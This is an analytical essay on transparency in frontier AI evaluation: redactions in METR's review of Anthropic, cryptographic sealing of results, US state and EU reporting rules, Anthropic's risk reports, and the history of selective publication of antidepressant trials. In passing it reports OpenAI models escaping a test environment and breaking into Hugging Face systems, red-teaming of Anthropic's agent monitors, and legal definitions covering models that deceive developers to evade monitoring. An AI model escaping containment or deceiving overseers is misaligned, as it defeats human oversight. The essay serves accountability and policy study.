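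Real conversations are much harder to release. Removing names may not be enough when someone has described a divorce, an illness and a dispute at work, and waiting a year doesn't make these details less private. Confidential access is a better solution. Researchers could read a sample on the developer's premises and take away only statistics. Transcripts of conversations with simulated users don't raise this privacy problem, so a developer that uses both real and simulated conversations in its tests can at least publish the simulated ones.

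### Trade secrets and faster rivals

A competitor could copy an expensive training method from a few published paragraphs. The company that developed it can't undo the disclosure and may lose the legal right to treat the method as confidential. But trade secrets mostly concern how a developer built a model, while evaluation results describe what the model does, so details such as a pass mark or a confidence interval would be of little use to a competitor.

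The two overlap when a test relies on valuable software or evaluates the company's own research. In the first case, the developer can describe the tools it gave a model without publishing the code. Delaying publication also helps, because rivals often discover similar methods themselves and the secret loses its value.

Disclosures that help rivals go faster are a separate concern, because the harm would fall on the public. A company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly for society to manage has a reason to keep an efficient training method secret even if it doesn't care about profits. But the same secrecy also protects its profits, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted paragraph which motive was decisive. The same argument could also be used to withhold most of the evidence about how fast AI is improving, which governments would need to decide whether to slow it down.

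Publishing aggregate results is the most useful compromise, because a statement that research is going twice as fast as before contains no method that a rival could copy. Delaying publication is less useful than it is for ordinary trade secrets, because the evidence may matter most while it is new. If the pace of progress has doubled, a 12-month delay covers what used to be two years of progress. That leaves confidential access as the way to share the details.

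### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has unusually detailed rules on these questions. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists four grounds for redacting the company's risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, and the second ground includes "other confidential business information", which could cover a great deal. Anthropic promises to note every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for each, although it warns that the reason will often be very general.

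An outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the employee responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) can each decide that a report meets this description.

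Anthropic therefore decides whether its own rule applies, subject to some checks. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. The Trust can also request a review of any report, though the review may be private.

The first condition may soon cause disagreement. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it relied on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this, but it defines "highly capable" as a property of a particular model, so Anthropic could argue that none of its present models qualifies. Someone reading the rule for its purpose would probably say that Anthropic's next significantly redacted report needs a review.

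Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewers must be experts in dangerous capabilities, and the policy rules out teams that depend entirely on the goodwill of AI companies. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who work on the review, and their managers, can't have a financial interest either, or a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.

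Reviewers see nearly everything. Anthropic may remove material from their copy only to comply with the law or to protect its legal rights, and the policy rules out removing it just because it is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish comments within 30 days. They must say whether the report contains enough information, whether they disagree with its main claims, and whether the redactions are reasonable and matter to those disagreements. They can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's design, size or cost, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

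Reviewers have sometimes had worse terms than these. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they expect different terms in future. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

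However, the rules have a gap, because a company can mark a redaction only where it has removed something. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no redactions, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic had summarized its internal tests and staff survey in the report instead of including them and redacting parts. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Under Anthropic's policy, a thin report with nothing to redact would be less likely to need an outside review than a full report with redactions.

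### METR's assessment of research speed

The hardest test of these ideas so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026. The same project also produced METR's review of the August risk report, published the same day. METR held about 15 interviews and put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

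Few outsiders have seen as much of a developer's research as METR saw of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area of research, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

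Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed, also with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can examine part of the evidence for this. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.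 When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. From this evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or that its rate had nearly tripled.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

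Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two honest analysts could disagree about whether the same measurements showed that the pace of research had risen by half or doubled, or about how much of the change was due to AI. The public can't tell how another analyst would have interpreted the redacted evidence.

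METR did a good deal to earn that trust. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. But even without taking money, METR depends on developers for access, and it noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

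Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. It did this partway through the check, before METR had reached any conclusion, so that part of the planned evidence was never produced. No redaction rule would cover this, because there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, soon asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it or the omitted information. White repeated that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company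 continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a committee in private. This is a strong reply, because neither of White's reasons applies if the committee keeps the report confidential. Anthropic might still fear a leak, and could reasonably ask how the committee would store the report and who would read it. White's letter doesn't discuss either question.

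Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. The letter is weaker evidence for that, since a company worried about a race would also want to keep its methods from rivals. It does show that the two motives are hard to separate when a company gives both for the same redactions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version. If an evaluator refused to allow any redactions, a developer could deny it access.

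### Sealing a result for later

When a developer withholds a result, readers may worry that it will change the result before publishing it. A cryptographic hash can rule this out. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

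The developer puts the result in a file, *m*, adds a long random number, *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

published string = SHA-256(*r*, *m*)

When the developer releases the result a year later, it also releases the random number *r*. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. The random number is necessary because there are only 1,001 possible scores from 0.0 to 100.0, and without it a laptop could quickly hash them all to find the one that matched.

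The developer can also seal thousands of item-level results with one string. It hashes each result together with a random number, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To reveal one result out of 1,024, it needs to publish only that result, its random number and ten other hashes. An outside reviewer could then choose 60 sealed transcripts at random and check the marking. If the developer had marked 5% of all the sealed transcripts wrongly, the reviewer would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding no mistakes.

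A hash proves only that the file has not changed since the developer published the hash. It doesn't prove that the result was true, that the test was good, or that the file contained every run. A developer could also publish hashes of five different results and later reveal only the most flattering one, so each hash needs to belong to a named test in an evaluation inventory. The date is reliable only if the hash appeared somewhere the developer can't edit, such as a public register. A hash also can't force the developer to reveal the file, and if the developer refuses, readers know only that it published a hash of something.

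Hashes could still have been useful in the dispute over METR's assessment. If METR had published a hash of its unredacted report, Byrne's committee could check that any confidential copy it received was the same document. The public could do the same if Anthropic ever released the report.

### Evidence, verdicts and access

The strongest argument against publishing only conclusions comes from METR's own staff. Six weeks before the assessment of Anthropic appeared, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside evaluators should share as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. The essay concerns the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims leave out important questions and are too vague for evaluators to verify, as many people want them to. There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would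 try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it is missing, and that investigators should produce it as scientists do.

Cotra expects three benefits from publishing it. Developers would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view on difficult questions of interpretation.

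The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, because rivals who learn from published detail how to monitor a model may also learn how to train one faster. Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property will prevent perfect transparency. Details about monitoring and training can often be separated, and a developer could publish much more about its safety practices without revealing how it trains its models. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to separate, because a good explanation of why research has sped up may also show rivals how to speed up their own.

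Some AI companies have promised to let evaluators inspect their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that this access is not evidence in itself, and that the question is how to make it produce useful results. METR's work in 2026 shows that more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, but Cotra thinks they published enough for a careful reader to interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. At Anthropic, METR had eleven weeks and far more data, but the public got much less of the evidence.

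*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how to make this kind of access routine. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually in its offices. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more.

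Working on site makes confidential access safer. Developers can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take out of the building, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. This weakens the case for refusing access because of trade secrets, but it doesn't settle what the public should learn afterwards. The study lists four options:

- no information about the review
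- a statement that it took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

A bare statement that a review took place is close to useless, because it would read the same whether the review found nothing or found severe problems. A summary gives readers a verdict they can't check. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports, at least every quarter, with the findings, the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. METR's November assessment falls somewhere between a summary and a detailed report, because it describes its method in detail but omits much of the evidence.

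They would give developers a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that a developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Developers that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

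METR could already disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so the main change would be to limit what Anthropic could redact. The effect would depend on how the contract defined the grounds for redaction. If they included "information that could accelerate other developers", Anthropic might have removed the same evidence. But it would have had to tie each redaction to a ground agreed in advance, and METR could have told readers which redactions it thought fit poorly.

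## What regular reporting do laws and company policies already require?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules on what the largest AI developers must report about the dangers of their models. The most detailed and frequent reports go to officials in confidence, and the public gets a summary when a developer releases a model. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, promising to publish a risk report every three to six months.

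### Four sets of rules

California's Senate Bill 53 came first. It became law in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the full text, and Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), which contains the codified version of the main section, shows no amendments.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also adopted California's definition of a large developer. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect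 on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

The three state laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish anything about risk. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million has to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not test results.

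Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, by other appropriate methods. The relevant part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

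| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public report at release | Summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Regular report to government | Summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Similar to New York, with less clear wording | Full model report at release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models |
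| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Government's annual report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 | Not part of the code |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Annual audit | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Not set by the code |

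### What the public gets at release

In all three states, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

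None of the laws defines "summary." A developer could write that it tested a model for biological and cyber risks, that the model crossed none of its thresholds, and that one outside organization took part in the testing. That would arguably satisfy the law, although readers would not know how many questions the tests contained, how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities, or how close the model came to a threshold. Illinois requires summaries to be machine-readable so that claims are easier to verify. This will help researchers who collect results automatically, but they still won't have any test settings that the developer leaves out.

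The duty covers only assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework. If the framework calls for four tests and the developer runs ten, the law gives readers no clear right to learn about the other six. An evaluation inventory would close this gap, but none of the three states requires one.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the reports further. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm that builds up over many separate conversations doesn't count, however large the total. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress would therefore fall outside all three laws. California's separate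 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires only a count of crisis referrals.

### What developers send to the states

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

The summaries are due every three months unless the developer has another "reasonable schedule". In California, the developer can set that schedule itself by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. It could report once a year and defend that as reasonable. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services would first have to agree to the schedule.

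All three laws refer to a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has made no assessment may have nothing to send. This loophole is limited because the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and must do what it describes. But the developer also decides how often the framework calls for an assessment.

The public can't read these summaries because each state exempts them from its public-records law. Officials must instead produce their own annual reports. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and governor anonymized, combined information about critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general will do the same for reports from employees who raise concerns. Neither report has to include test results or anything from the quarterly summaries.

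New York and Illinois give officials more freedom. Their annual reports can include any information the responsible agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. An agency could therefore describe trends across the confidential summaries. New York's office can also consider new publication requirements, so the state could ask for more detail without passing another law.

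The incident figures will need careful reading. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

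Only the last can occur without injury or property damage. Most near misses will therefore not be counted, and a report of zero incidents could follow a year of serious failures that happened to do no harm. Combining the figures will also hide a lot because so few companies report. If there were two incidents in a year, officials could hardly describe either in detail without revealing which developer was responsible.

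### False statements, penalties and audits

The state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes in a young science, but it would also make many misleading summaries hard to punish. For example, Anthropic had a reason for discounting the missing answer in its staff survey, so it would probably have had a defence even if a court agreed with METR that "none" was inaccurate.

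Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against a large developer. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest such developer, and much less for the biggest. The maximum applies to each violation, so missing several reports would cost more than missing one. Even so, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

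A penalty also depends on someone noticing the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from a US advocacy group, points out that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which could help an investigation, but the law does not assign any agency to routinely compare them with the public versions.

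Illinois addresses part of this problem by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must report any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what evidence it examined. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

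The audit covers compliance with the law's main section. A company could comply by following a weak framework, so passing the audit would not mean that a model was safe. But the same section also bans misleading statements, so the auditor has grounds to compare the company's public claims with its private evidence, as METR did for two of Anthropic's risk reports. It is uncertain how thoroughly auditors will do this, since the developer chooses and pays them and can hire a different firm the following year. The act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so they may not be able to judge the auditor's work.

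The federal government has taken a voluntary approach to audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September, and neither covers publishing evaluation results.

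### The EU's model reports

The EU code calls for far more evidence than the state laws do. By the time a developer puts a model on the market, it must give the European AI Office, part of the Commission, a model report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply. The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that argument. The STREAM standard calls for developers to publish many of these details. The code allows redactions only where national security law requires them.

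The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick only its most reassuring transcripts. But five samples will probably miss rare problems. If the developer had marked 5% of its transcripts wrongly, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that all five samples were marked correctly. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

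Developers must update a report when something materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. Each update lists what changed and why, so officials can follow a model over time.

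The public may see very little of this. Under the code, developers are asked to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A developer that follows the code could therefore give officials its item-level results and transcripts but give the public only a few paragraphs.

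The confidential reports are still valuable if officials have time to study them. The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough staff, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, accessing models and recalling them, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The code also defines risk more broadly than the American rules do. It directs developers to consider public mental health, discrimination and privacy when they look for systemic risks, and it always requires them to assess harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's missing figures on distressed users could be relevant to such a report, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models' capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market.

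### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic (2026) explains in a log of policy changes that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks after publishing one of these reports in February 2026, it rewrote its policy to require periodic risk reports that each cover all its publicly released models.

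The current policy, version 3.4, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model publicly available on that date, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Such internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement.

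A model that Anthropic starts using internally the day after a coverage date could wait about seven months to appear in a scheduled report, because the report for that date comes out 30 days later and the next one six months after that. Off-cycle updates are supposed to prevent this for the most important models. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so a slow assessment delays the update.

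Each report must explain which catastrophic risks Anthropic considered and why, and must give evaluation results and describe safeguards for every model it covers. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, both for each type of threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy requires the company to acknowledge significant risks even if it believes its rivals' models are nearly as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

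Anthropic must also look back at its previous report. It must disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what it had described, and any missed goals from its safety roadmap. It must also consider whether its decisions to use riskier models internally between reports still look reasonable given what it has learned since. System cards have no equivalent review, because developers normally write them to describe new models rather than to check earlier claims.

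The required review doesn't include a list of tests that Anthropic has dropped or replaced since the last report. Anthropic can also change its thresholds between reports. It published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in May it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers who compare the February and August reports therefore need to check whether the risk has changed or only the definition of the threshold.

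A fixed schedule can also lower the quality of the tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round three days late, and that the extra time had helped staff better elicit the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a reasonable argument against very frequent testing, but a developer could still publish its existing results every three months and note which tests it hadn't repeated.

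If Anthropic missed a risk report, it would break its own policy but not necessarily the law. California requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but Anthropic writes that it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate documents, so its promise to publish risk reports may not be legally binding. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to the reports, because it covers such statements wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic also promises to commission, about once a year, an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. The review would reveal a missing report, but it is not meant to assess whether the conclusions in published reports were right.

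### What the August 2026 edition disclosed

In the August edition, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its safeguards had gone unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web reported that 133 million chats with contractors had run without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. In the same edition, Anthropic acknowledged that the most serious risks had risen and gave a less confident "low" rating for automated research.

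The gap in the filters shows why regular reports are useful even where developers must report incidents. Unless someone was hurt or a model had deceived the company, the gap would not have been a critical safety incident under any of the state laws. A system card would have been an odd place to mention it, because it wasn't a property of a new model. But it was a departure from the safeguards Anthropic had described, and Anthropic's policy requires the company to report such departures.

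One edition can't prove that the schedule caused the disclosure, since Anthropic might have announced the problem anyway. But the schedule at least set a date by which the company had to either mention the gap or knowingly leave it out. The changed ratings depend more directly on regular reporting, because readers can only see that a risk has risen if the company assessed it before and publishes the new assessment even when it looks worse.

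Other developers mostly publish results when they release products. OpenAI, for instance, has published its mental health results in system cards and updates, at irregular intervals and with changing measures. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only that model. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored don't even commit the company to a clear testing schedule.

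The state laws may make it easier for these companies to start reporting publicly. Any large developer that assesses the risks of its internal models must already prepare regular summaries of those assessments for California, and will soon have to do so for New York and Illinois. It would mainly need to decide what to remove before publishing a version of the same summary.

### "Trust but verify"

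California's law is based on the "trust but verify" approach recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make the case for this approach in more detail in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and what they learn can inform later laws.

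A good argument for letting developers choose the tests is that legislators can't rewrite a statute every time a test stops being informative. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026, so a law that had prescribed them a year or two earlier would now require companies to collect uninformative scores.

The same freedom lets developers decide how demanding their obligations will be. A company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the law penalizes it for failing to do what it promised. This could encourage vague promises, because a commitment to test every month is easier to break than one to test "as appropriate". Companies must publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, which discourages them from weakening their promises later but doesn't stop them from starting with weak ones.

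Verification is the weaker half of California's approach. Officials receive summaries and review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't give them a routine way to inspect the underlying tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. ARI is more critical and considers the law unfit to be a national standard. It quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who said that the bill "does a little, not enough."

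Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organizations with a stake in its subject. Two of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Michael Chen, now work at Anthropic and at the California agency that receives developers' reports, respectively. Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They are a reason to judge its case for trusting companies by its arguments rather than its contributors' authority. But Chen's move also puts someone who has studied the law's weaknesses at the agency that will implement it.

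Lawmakers could continue to let developers choose their evaluations but give them less control over what the public learns. They could require each developer to list all its evaluations, publish basic details such as sample sizes, and explain any test it has dropped. The EU code already requires developers to report all relevant results, but only to officials, and auditors in Illinois will soon be able to see the unredacted documents. Neither gives the public a complete list of the tests a developer has run.

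## How did medicine get companies to report unfavourable trial results?

Drug companies once had much the same freedom to report selectively that AI developers have now, and journals and governments have spent more than 20 years trying to limit it. Researchers have measured selective reporting especially well for antidepressants, because they could compare the results companies gave the regulator with those doctors could read.

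### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It has to set its methods in advance and later hand over the raw data, so the FDA has a record of the failures as well as the successes. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared that record with what medical journals had published. They took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article on each trial.

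| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) reported apparent successes, whereas the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%).

In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgement, the drug had not significantly beaten a placebo on the primary outcome, the measure a company names in advance as the main test. Each article highlighted another result as if it were the main one. Nine articles left out the primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

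Turner and colleagues also measured the drugs' effect as the difference between patients' average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' results. The effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so doctors who relied on the journals saw an effect 32% too large. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's data.

The study's figures also allow a rough breakdown of the inflation. The FDA's data for the published trials alone give an effect of 0.37, so leaving out trials accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation, and the way journal articles presented the remaining trials accounts for about 0.04. In AI, an evaluation inventory would help with omitted evaluations but do little about how developers present the ones they report.

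The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs, so the journals also distorted the picture of which drugs worked best. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, every fluoxetine trial in the set was published in a journal, but 67% of the bupropion trials were not. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them.

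A follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six negative trials were never published. The other two appeared only in a joint article that combined their results and used a different method of handling dropouts, which turned two negative results into one significant positive result.

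The inflation fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, though as a share of the effect in the FDA's data it fell only from 32% to about 21%. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. All eight badly reported trials concerned two of the four drugs, so the improvement could partly reflect which companies happened to be in the sample.

The follow-up also lists each trial's public registration number, if it had one. All 22 trials with a number appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one never did. Registration may have made trials harder to hide. But the unregistered trials may simply have been older, and lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing companies to be more open.

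### Registration, a named outcome and a deadline

The main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials whose sponsors had registered them in advance. The following year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. The editors could get companies to register trials without a law because companies wanted their trials in respected journals.

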